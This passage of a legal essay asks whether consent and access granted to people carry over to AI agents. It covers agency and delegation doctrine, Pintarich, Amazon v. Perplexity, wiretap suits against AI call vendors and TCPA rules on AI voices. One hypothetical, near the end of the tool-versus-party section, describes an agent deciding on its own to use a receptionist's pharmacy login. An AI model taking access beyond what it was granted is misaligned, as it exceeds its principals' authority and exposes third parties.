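However, the rule against transfer doesn't by itself prevent an AI from making the call. The clinic probably holds the patient's permission, and the clinic hasn't changed. Likewise, the patent rule wouldn't have stopped Permaglass from replacing its glassworkers with machines. The *Restatement of Agency* treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the AI's call would count as the clinic's own. But the patient might still have a substantial interest in who speaks to her, even if the clinic is legally responsible for the call. The pharmacy's login raises a more serious problem, because the pharmacy issued it to one receptionist.

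### What people rely on in a particular person

Patent holders mainly want to keep control over their rivals, and an AI run by the licensee doesn't threaten that control. The other cases suggest four reasons to care who acts: skill, trust, discretion and accountability.

Of the reasons for giving permission to a particular person, skill is the one an AI can most easily satisfy. If it makes reminder calls as clearly as the receptionist did, a patient who cared only about clear calls has lost nothing. But equal skill isn't always enough. Before Perna's trial, a panel of a judge, a lawyer and a doctor had found no basis for his complaints about the diagnosis, the treatment or the surgery itself, but his complaint about who operated didn't depend on those other complaints.

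He had lost the chance to rely on someone he trusted. He knew Pirozzi from earlier treatment, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey described a patient's decision to have surgery as putting his life in the hands of a known and trusted doctor. LSU Law Center's *Ghost Surgery* asserts that patients and jurors don't regard surgeons as interchangeable. This kind of trust comes from one person's experience of another, so it doesn't pass to a replacement, whether human or AI. A patient has to form a new opinion of the replacement, which she can do only if she knows about the change. For a reminder call, she may not have trusted anyone in particular. It would be different if she had told one receptionist about a medical condition and asked her to keep it to herself.

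Discretion matters when a task leaves choices open. Someone who asks a friend to choose a present wants that friend's judgement, but anyone could post it. An AI that reads out the time of Tuesday's appointment makes almost no choices. In variant (b), the AI decides whom to offer tooth whitening, which the clinic might once have left to someone who knew the patients. The AI may base that decision on something this person would have thought tactless to use, such as a note about stained teeth.

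The clinic would still be responsible for the AI's calls, just as section 318 keeps the original supplier liable, but an employee is accountable in ways that an AI is not. The clinic can ask a receptionist why she rang someone, and reprimand or dismiss her. A surgeon who misleads a patient about who will operate can face professional discipline. The clinic can correct an AI or switch it off, but the AI has no career or licence to lose. If the grantor was relying on a professional's fear of losing hers, a company's liability may be a poor replacement.

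### Officials who hold power for others

Officials exercise powers that belong to the public, so they may not decide for themselves who else can use them. An old legal maxim holds that a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). If a legislature gives a minister the power to requisition factories, courts presume that it meant only the minister to have that power. Software can impose the same limit by barring the holder of a credential from passing it on. But most government departments could not function if the maxim were applied strictly.

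English law avoids this through *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). In wartime, an official at the Ministry of Works had signed a notice requisitioning a food factory, and its owners objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that they didn't need to, because ministers have too many functions to perform in person and responsible officials act in their name. He reasoned that the official's decision is legally the minister's own, so no power has been delegated. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and would also have to answer for giving an important decision to someone too junior.

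Some powers are too serious for anyone but the person named in the law to exercise. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. The law had given the Secretary of State the power to order his detention without trial, but a more junior minister had made the order. The Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider such cases personally, so the detention had never been lawful.

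Lord Greene's reasoning only partly fits an AI. His point about the volume of government work applies even more strongly to tasks that a machine can do by the thousand, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a system as well as for a civil servant. But he had in mind responsible officials, whom a minister can choose for their rank and experience and who can question a doubtful instruction.

US courts treat delegation to an agency's own staff differently from delegation to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide where phone companies must share parts of their networks with competitors. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency is presumed to be allowed to delegate its powers to subordinates, but may delegate them to outsiders only if Congress has affirmatively authorized it. Delegating to outsiders makes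 it less clear who is accountable, and outsiders may not share the agency's aims. An agency may still ask them for facts and advice, as long as it makes the decision itself.

An AI system that an agency rents from a company fits neither category well. It works inside the agency but is not a subordinate official, and the company may know more than the agency about how the system reaches its answers.

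### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether an official letter can be a decision if nobody made up their mind. Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late, and in November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then entered some details into a system that generated letters from templates.

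The letter went out in a Deputy Commissioner's name. It contained an agreement to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano had not read it. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid the full sum on the last day.

The tax office later told Pintarich it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. He replied that the letter had already settled the matter, so the power to waive was used up. Celantano testified that he had made no decision about the interest. He thought he lacked the authority to waive so much, though he had it.

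All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant Pintarich would owe nothing more if he paid the stated sum. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but no one with authority had reached the conclusion. They took this test from an earlier immigration case, but conceded that the dispute there was about the outward act.

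Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that the test described how people usually make decisions, but suspected that this was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano's letter passed this test, though a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr thought the tax office would have been in the same position if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed the typist's faulty version without checking it. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter by pointing to their private thoughts, and Pintarich's bank had also relied on this letter.

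The tax office was not using its template system to make decisions about interest, so the majority didn't have to say what happens when an agency deliberately leaves a decision to software. Their test suggests that even then, a notice no person has thought about would not be a decision, however official it looks. In this case the rule released the government from a promise on which a citizen had relied, although one might expect such a rule to protect citizens from machines.

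### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can remove the doubt by expressly authorizing a computer to make decisions. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation. The drafters evidently didn't want to depend on *Carltona*. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that Australian primary legislation contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer as of 2024. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), treats express authority as a requirement whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation, and says the law must name, by position or title, a person who has ultimate responsibility.

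Australia went further in August 2026 by amending the law on its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. According to the NDIS (2026), Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day. People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* lists automated administrative action among the changes that begin seven days after signing.

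According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for a computer program to take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The law then treats the program's action as the chief executive's own.

For actions of this kind, the chief executive must first issue a written instrument that lists circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances have to be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, the instrument could require the program to approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. Any case outside the listed circumstances goes to a human. The mental process that *Pintarich* required still takes place, but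 earlier, because the chief executive reaches one conclusion about a whole class of cases before any of them arises.

This solution revives an older worry about automating discretion. An official with discretion is supposed to consider the case at hand, but the Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that an automated system may apply fixed criteria where each case deserves a decision on its merits. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) criticised the bill for a similar reason, arguing that a discretionary decision has no single right answer and that someone has to weigh the factors. Brennan and colleagues, who work there, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretion. They wanted Parliament to allow such automation only where the discretion would clearly benefit the person concerned.

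The department replies that cases needing real judgement will still go to people. The provisions it has listed so far mostly support this, since they largely concern claims and payments. The agency processes more than 660,000 of these a day. But the minister can add other provisions by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. A decision also remains valid even if the chief executive has failed to take reasonable steps to keep the program within the law, although people can still challenge it in court on other grounds.

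Only the chief executive may set up a program to decide the claims, and they may not delegate that power. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing notes that none of the chief executive's other powers carries an explicit ban on delegation.

Few countries have general rules on the subject. The Law Commission of England and Wales included automated public decisions in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) and takes the view that no specific legal framework governs them (Legal Futures, *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*). New Zealand's government asked for a similar review in April 2026 (New Zealand Law Commission, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, 2026). In Australia, an independent member of parliament introduced a bill for a mandatory framework in September (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*,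 2026). *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

### Preparing a decision and making it

Ministers relied on clerks to summarise files long before computers existed, and calculators and databases later took over some of the clerks' work without anyone asking the legislature for permission. If a minister is allowed to sign a letter that a junior official drafted, it may seem arbitrary to object when software drafts it.

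The usual reply is that preparing a decision differs from making it. Australian law relies on this distinction. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, a program needs statutory authority to make a decision, but generally not to do calculations or recommend an outcome. The D.C. Circuit draws much the same distinction between taking advice and handing over the decision. The reply is a good one when the official reads the advice and could reject it.

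The distinction is weaker when the official has no real choice. Since July 2024, Australian assessors have used a software tool to set funding packages for older people who need care. Brennan and colleagues report that the assessors must accept whatever outcome the tool generates, and that people had made 834 requests for review by March 2026.

In May 2026, a US court examined who had actually decided to cancel more than $100 million in grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the agency's chair signed the cancellation notices, but staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) drafted and sent them after using ChatGPT to search for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

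According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, the court found that DOGE had effectively controlled the decisions and overridden the agency's leaders, although Congress had never given it that authority. The court also held the terminations unconstitutional, so its ruling did not rest on authority alone. The outsiders who took over the decisions were people, who used ChatGPT as a search tool. But if the chair's signature could not make DOGE's choices the agency's own, it is hard to see why a signature would do so for choices made by software.

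The clinic faces a small version of this problem in variant (d). If the AI fills in an order on the pharmacy's portal and the receptionist checks it before sending it, she still places the order. But if she approves forty waiting orders in two minutes, she spends three seconds on each, and the pharmacy is in practice dealing with the AI.

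## Whether the AI is a tool or a new party

A patient who agrees to let a clinic phone her doesn't need to consent separately to the telephone it uses. But if the clinic gives her number to an outside call centre, the caller is a new party, and telephone law has its own rules on whether her consent extends to a contractor. An AI receptionist resembles both in some ways. If it is the clinic's tool, the permission she gave the clinic usually covers it, but if the AI or the company that runs it is a separate party, that party needs permission too.

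Permission given to a person usually covers the tools she uses, but not always, because the grantor can object to a tool. For example, a museum may admit a visitor but ban her tripod, and a pharmacy may let a receptionist use its portal but bar her software from it.

### Software as an instrument

US agency law treats software as a tool, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Powell notes that only a person can be a principal or an agent, and under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, a person must have the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Comment e, which Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

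It follows that a program can't hold or exceed a permission, and Wu concludes that only the company behind the program can. So if a new party has joined the clinic's calls, it is the software vendor. But the rule doesn't settle whether a new party has joined, because both the clinic that put the program on the phones and the vendor whose servers run it could claim to be using it.

Powell expects autonomous systems to test the rule. Some scholars want to go further, as Desai and Riedl report in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). One proposal, from a podcast with the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, is to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Goldstein and Salib argue that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon and that the law should then treat such software as it treats humans. If the law accepted either view, a clinic that put an AI on its phones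 would be delegating to a new party, and the patient could ask whether the clinic was allowed to do so.

Desai and Riedl reject this approach because they regard AI agents as fundamentally software. They use agency law to identify harms and look to engineering to prevent them. For example, a website can offer an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests from outside software. This limits what an agent can do without relying on incentives or penalties. They concede that computer science has no real counterpart to a human agent's duty of loyalty. An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), finds a similar gap for third parties who deal with an agent, as both the patient and the pharmacy do.

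### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case on this question concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the parts communicate. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon:

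1. The browser loads a page from Amazon, using the customer's account if she has logged in.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with her request, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle.
4. The assistant clicks, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

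Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon alleged in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer formally demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), and Amazon sued in November.

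Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. It also relied on a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces her reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social platform, used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed authorization from both the users and Facebook. Judge Chesney called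 Amazon's case a close question but thought Amazon was likely to win for the same reason, since the assistant had the customers' permission to use their accounts but not Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the appeal hearing, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone regarding Apple as the shopper. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in itself, and said that much of the case depended on the proper analogy, according to Stockopedia.

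On 4 August the court vacated the injunction against Perplexity. It held that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling. He had called the March decision "shockingly poor", and he credited the appeals court with recognising that the software acts on users' instructions.

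But calling the assistant a tool could not decide the case alone. A company can access a computer system through a tool, and Amazon argued that Perplexity did so when its servers told the assistant where to click. The court's answer depended on the route the data took. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but only the customer's browser contacted Amazon. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* partly on this ground, since Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. It added that the earlier opinion was mostly about authorization and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

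The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If using the assistant amounted to unauthorized access by Perplexity, customers who asked the assistant to buy something might be guilty of aiding a crime. The California claim failed along with the federal one because the state law, though it defines access more broadly, also concerns the person who gains or causes the access.

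### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing record. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, or whether on different facts it could control the assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

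Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it did not have to decide whose authorization mattered. If a later case finds that an AI company did access a website, the rule in *Power Ventures* will still apply, and the user's permission may not be enough.

Another open question is whether Amazon can use its terms of service to forbid customers from sending AI agents. The court said in a footnote that its ruling "does not impair" Amazon's ability to regulate access through those terms, but it didn't say whether a ban would be enforceable against every customer, or what Perplexity would owe if customers broke it. Wu notes that the terms already let Amazon close the accounts of people who break them by using agents, and that the record contains no sign that Amazon has closed any accounts for using Perplexity's assistant.

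Contract claims can succeed even when computer-access claims fail. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's automated copying of publicly available LinkedIn profiles did not breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ was later found to have broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against the company.

Courts have sometimes treated a ban on automated tools as a limit on how people may use their access, so that breaking the ban doesn't make the access unauthorized. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download files for Oracle's customers, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't violate California's computer-access law, because the customers were entitled to the files. A site owner who objects to automation may therefore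 still have no claim for computer trespass.

### Whose errand the software runs

Wu argues that the Ninth Circuit reached the right result through unreliable reasoning. Many agents now run on their makers' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If Perplexity moved its browser to its own servers, the legal answer might change, even though the same customer could give the same instruction and receive the same kettle.

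He proposes to ask whose task the software is carrying out. Courts would presume that an AI company carrying out a user's task shares the user's authorization, unless the website showed that the company was using the session for its own ends. Taking screenshots to find the right kettle would be part of the user's task, but using the customer's login to collect prices for Perplexity's own business would not.

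In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the law professor Orin Kerr defends a similar test for shared passwords. He once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments. She was acting for him, so his authorization covered her. But in a case he discusses, Rich bought a password from an employee of a LendingTree customer and used it to make money for himself. Kerr thinks Rich was in the same position as someone who had stolen the password. Similarly, an employee who has a house key to feed his boss's pets trespasses if he uses it to enter for some other reason.

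One objection is that the website's operator never sees the user's instruction, so it can't tell what task the software is performing. Wu replies that the operator can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest during a lawsuit. This reply works for anything the AI company does on the website, but it is weaker for what happens afterwards. If Perplexity trained a model on screenshots it had kept, for example, nothing would reach Amazon's servers. Eavesdropping laws are more relevant to such conduct than computer trespass laws.

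### When a vendor is listening in

The California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids reading or learning the contents of a phone call in transit without the consent of everyone on the line. People can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, so a business that receives a call is exempt. The dispute is over whether the company that supplies the business's AI is also exempt.

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces the dispute to two older cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich*, a man taped his own phone call and later played it to other people. This was lawful because the other speaker knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark*, a woman asked someone to listen secretly to her call with her former husband. Her permission as a party to the call did not protect the listener. California's highest court objected to an "unannounced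 second auditor", whether a person or a mechanical device.

An AI vendor could be like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the listener in *Ribas*. Courts have mainly used two tests to decide which. Under the *extension test*, the vendor counts as part of the business unless it uses the data for its own purposes. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the vendor FullStory recorded visitors' clicks and typing on Noom's website and stored the data for Noom to study. The plaintiffs didn't allege that FullStory used the data for its own purposes, so the court compared FullStory to the tape recorder.

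Under the *capability test*, a vendor is a third party if it *could* use the communications for its own purposes, even if it never does. *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) gives two reasons for this. First, a separate clause of the statute already punishes the use of intercepted information, and that clause would be largely redundant if a plaintiff had to prove use to show an interception. Second, the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the listener meant to do with what they heard.

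*Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to AI used on phone calls. Google sells customer service software that can speak to callers itself or give a human employee transcripts and suggested replies during a call. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a complaint about calls to Verizon because the privacy law exempts telephone companies and their agents (*Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*). The plaintiffs tried again, and on 10 February 2025 the court let their case proceed. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business client agreed, which was enough to suggest that it was capable of doing so.

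Google also argued that its software had done the listening and that software isn't a person. The court replied that Google is a person in law and had acted through its technology. Eighteen months later the Ninth Circuit held that an AI assistant is not a person, and Perplexity won. The two rulings are consistent because the statutes forbid different acts. The wiretap law prohibits learning callers' words without consent, and Google's system had received those words. Perplexity's servers received pictures of Amazon's pages but had not entered Amazon's computers, which the CFAA requires for a violation. In both cases the software was a tool, and the court had to decide who had used it to commit the prohibited act.

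*Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to the dental clinic. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in California to order a delivery, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She alleged that the voice belonged to ConverseNow, and that the company recorded her name, address and card number and used its customers' calls to improve its product. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because nobody at Domino's had been on the line. In August 2025 the court rejected this argument because Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's, and it adopted the capability test. Under this ruling, an AI company may count as an eavesdropper even when its system is the only other voice on the call.

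Other courts still treat a vendor as a third party only if it uses the data for its own purposes. Several dismissed claims over online chat software because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the vendor used the chats for anything except its client's benefit, and one rejected a claim against a vendor that only stored the data. A smaller group of courts asks only whether the vendor is a separate legal entity, a test that would make almost every outside supplier a third party. Holland & Knight (2026) report that in November 2025 a federal court in San Diego acknowledged the division and let a suit proceed against Invoca, whose AI analyses calls to its clients. All these rulings concern whether a complaint may go forward, so they don't establish what the vendors did.

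The aim of the capability test is sensible, because a caller cannot check what a vendor does with her words after the call. But most companies that process calls on their own servers could technically use them for something else, so the test would leave the extension category nearly empty. A test based on actual use is easier to defend, but it would not protect the caller until the vendor had already used what she said.

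### SoundHound, Granola and the recording notice

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes two recent complaints, both so far only allegations. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and SoundHound's voice agent answered. She alleges that it transcribed the call as it happened, took her name and card details, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She relies partly on the privacy policy in which SoundHound says it uses conversations to improve its services.

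*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns software that takes notes in meetings. Some such products join a video call as a visible participant, but Granola allegedly captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so nobody else can see it. The complaint alleges that the company advertises this as an advantage, that notifying other participants is optional, and that, on some plans, Granola uses anonymised meetings to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other participants can't opt out. A patient whose dentist ran such software during an appointment would be in the same position.

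Plaintiffs still have to show some harm. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail and other services. A federal court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the users had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended it.

The woman who called Chipotle heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice did not mention that an outside AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. The notice may still hurt part of her case, because one section of the California law protects only confidential calls, and a caller who has heard the notice can hardly expect not to be recorded. But the section at issue in *Ribas* requires consent to someone's learning the contents of the call as it takes place, and a call can be recorded without anyone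 learning its contents.

A company could reply that the notice doesn't limit who makes the recording or what happens to it, and that callers have long known that businesses review calls for quality. On this view, a caller who stays on the line has accepted whatever usually goes with a recording, like Jimeno, who said nothing about the paper bag in his car.

This reply works for some uses of AI. If a supervisor may listen to the recording, software that transcribes it for the supervisor adds little that the caller hadn't already accepted. The reply works much less well when an outside supplier uses the call to build its own products. A typical caller would take "recorded" to mean that the business is keeping a record of its dealings with her, not that a supplier she has never heard of is improving something it sells to other businesses. The business is also better placed than the caller to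 remove the doubt, because it could name the supplier and the use in one more sentence.

### Hard cases for the distinction

The tests depend on different facts, so the same AI system can be a tool under one test and bring in a new party under another.

| Test | What it looks at | The AI is only a tool if | The AI company is a new party if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The route the data takes | The user's own browser contacts the website | Its servers contact the website, or it controls the agent closely enough (both left open) |
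| Extension test | What the vendor does with the data | It handles the data only for its client | It uses the data for itself |
| Capability test | What the vendor could do with the data | It could not use the data for itself | It could, whether or not it does |
| Wu's errand test | Whose purpose the software serves | It carries out the user's task | It uses the session for its own ends |

**A model on the clinic's own machines.** Suppose the clinic runs the AI receptionist on a computer in its back office, and no recording leaves the building. The AI is a tool under all four tests, because no outside company receives the patient's words or contacts anyone's website. The patient may still object to talking to a machine, but she would be objecting to how the call is handled. If the clinic later trains the model on her calls, there is still no new party, although EU data law may treat the training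 as a new purpose. The answer could change if the supplier can log in remotely and copy the recordings, because the California courts look for that capability.

If the AI runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor stores the recordings for ninety days but uses them only to serve the clinic, the vendor is still like a tape recorder under the extension test. Under the capability test, the answer depends on what stops the vendor from using the recordings for its own purposes. Google's terms let it use the data itself if the client agreed, and that counted against it. A contract that forbids such use outright should help the vendor. Encryption that only the clinic can undo should help more, because the vendor then couldn't analyse the calls even if it broke the contract. The plaintiff also has to allege the capability in some detail. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a court that used the capability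 test rejected a first complaint about chat software, then accepted a second that explained how the vendor used the chats to train its AI.

Storage matters much less under the CFAA. Perplexity received many screenshots from its users, but that did not mean it had entered Amazon's computers.

**An agent that chooses its own steps.** Suppose that in variant (d) nobody told the AI to use the receptionist's login. The clinic asked it to make sure a patient's prescription was ready, and the AI worked out that the pharmacy's portal was the quickest way to check. A telephone does only what its user makes it do, but much of the AI's conduct here depends on how the vendor trained the model. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that the maker of a more autonomous agent could still be liable.

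But more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more control by the vendor. An agent may take a step that neither the clinic nor the vendor expected or chose. The instrument rule helps to decide who should answer for the mistake, but it doesn't establish that the pharmacy permitted the entry. The errand test doesn't establish this either. The AI was plainly trying to do what the clinic wanted, but acting on the clinic's errand gave it only the access that the clinic already had.

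Perplexity's users each had their own Amazon account, but the pharmacy gave its login to one receptionist, who may no longer be using it once the AI has replaced her. The clinic can call the AI its tool, but then the clinic itself would need access. It would arguably have access if the pharmacy had issued the login to the clinic for any of its staff to use.

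## Consent to phone calls when an AI does the calling

Whether the clinic's AI is a tool matters less when it phones a patient, because the need for consent under US telephone law depends on the kind of voice she hears. The clinic can still need her consent even if the AI is plainly its own tool.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) bans using an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call mobile phones, except in an emergency or when the person called has given prior express consent. A similar ban covers using such a voice to call home landlines.

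A receptionist who dials the patient's number by hand and talks to her uses neither technology, so the clinic needs no consent under this rule. If the AI makes the same call the next day, the clinic does need consent. Its defence then depends on what the patient said at the desk in 2023, which had no effect under this rule while people made the calls.

### How the rule works

Someone checking a call against the rule can take the questions in this order:

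1. Did the business place the call? If the patient phones the clinic and an AI answers, the TCPA's consent rule does not apply, though she may have a wiretap claim.
2. Did the call use an artificial or prerecorded voice, or an automatic dialling system? If not, this rule does not apply.
3. Was there an emergency, or does an exemption apply?
4. Did the person called give prior express consent, and does it cover this call?
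5. Did the call include advertising? If so, regulations made by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) require the consent to be in writing.

The distinction in step 5 comes from the FCC, not the act. In 2012 the FCC decided to require written consent for recorded marketing calls but to accept spoken consent for "informational" ones, such as appointment reminders.

A caller without the required consent owes at least $500 per call, according to TCPAWorld's *CRITICAL CONSENT CHANGES*, a May 2026 post on a blog by lawyers who advise businesses that make such calls. The people called can sue, and class actions combine their claims. If the clinic's AI made one unlawful call to each of its 4,000 patients, the damages would start at $2 million.

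Exemptions won't help the clinic much. The FCC has exempted some healthcare calls to home landlines from parts of the rules, but the patient gave a mobile number. The act lets the FCC exempt calls to mobiles only if they are free to the person called, and the FCC has concluded that a call that counts against her allotted minutes doesn't qualify.

### Why an AI voice counts as artificial

The act does not define "artificial". In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary. The following month, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial because no person is speaking.

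The FCC also refused to exempt systems that claim to offer "the equivalent of a live agent". An AI receptionist therefore needs consent however well it converses. The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but held that people should be able to decide whether to receive them. It cited Congress's 1991 finding that people regard automated calls as a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message".

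An AI that can reschedule an appointment is less irritating than a recording that talks over people and can't answer a question, and an objector could say that Congress had such recordings in mind. But part of the nuisance comes from how cheaply a machine can make calls, and conversational AI is no improvement in that respect.

A test based on who is speaking has some odd results. The rule doesn't seem to cover a receptionist who reads out an AI's suggestions word for word, because the voice is hers, but it does cover an AI that reads out the receptionist's own script. The clinic also can't avoid the rule by having an employee supervise the AI. The FCC had already held that in "soundboard" calls, where a live agent listens and chooses which recorded clip to play, the agent's presence doesn't remove the need for consent, and it applied the same reasoning to AI.

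Besides getting consent, the caller must state at the start of the message which business is responsible for the call, and must also give a phone number for that business. If the message advertises something, it must offer a way to opt out of further calls. None of these rules requires the AI to disclose that it is an AI.

### The proposal to mention AI in consent forms

In August 2024 the FCC proposed to fill that gap. Callers using an AI voice would have to say so at the beginning of each call. When asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, businesses would also have to tell people that these may include AI-generated calls. Where the rules already required written consent, the agreement would have to specifically authorize AI-generated content.

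The FCC then turned to people who had already consented. Over decades, it said, many large companies had collected consents that complied with the existing rules, and they relied on those consents for a large volume of calls every day. It asked whether the new wording should apply only to new consents, and whether old ones should remain valid indefinitely or only for a limited time. It also asked whether an announcement at the start of the call would be enough to protect people who had agreed to artificial voices but might not want an AI.

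The premise of these questions is that consent to artificial voices already covers AI under the current rules. If so, a patient who agreed to "automated calls" in 2015 would also have agreed to a conversation with a language model, even though nobody had offered her one.

Saunders and Carter (2024) argued in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* that the FCC's proposal covered too many calls. They were writing for the National Consumer Law Center and three other organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They thought that a patient's existing consent to artificial or prerecorded calls should be enough if an AI voice merely tells her when her appointment is, in words that a human administrator chose, because it makes no difference to her whether she hears an AI or a recording.

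They wanted specific consent, and an announcement during the call, for two kinds of call that are more likely to mislead. One is an interactive call, in which the AI asks questions and responds to the answers. The other is a call in which the AI imitates a particular person or falsely claims to be from a business or government body. Their example was a debt collector's AI that presses someone to pay while she believes she is talking to a human.

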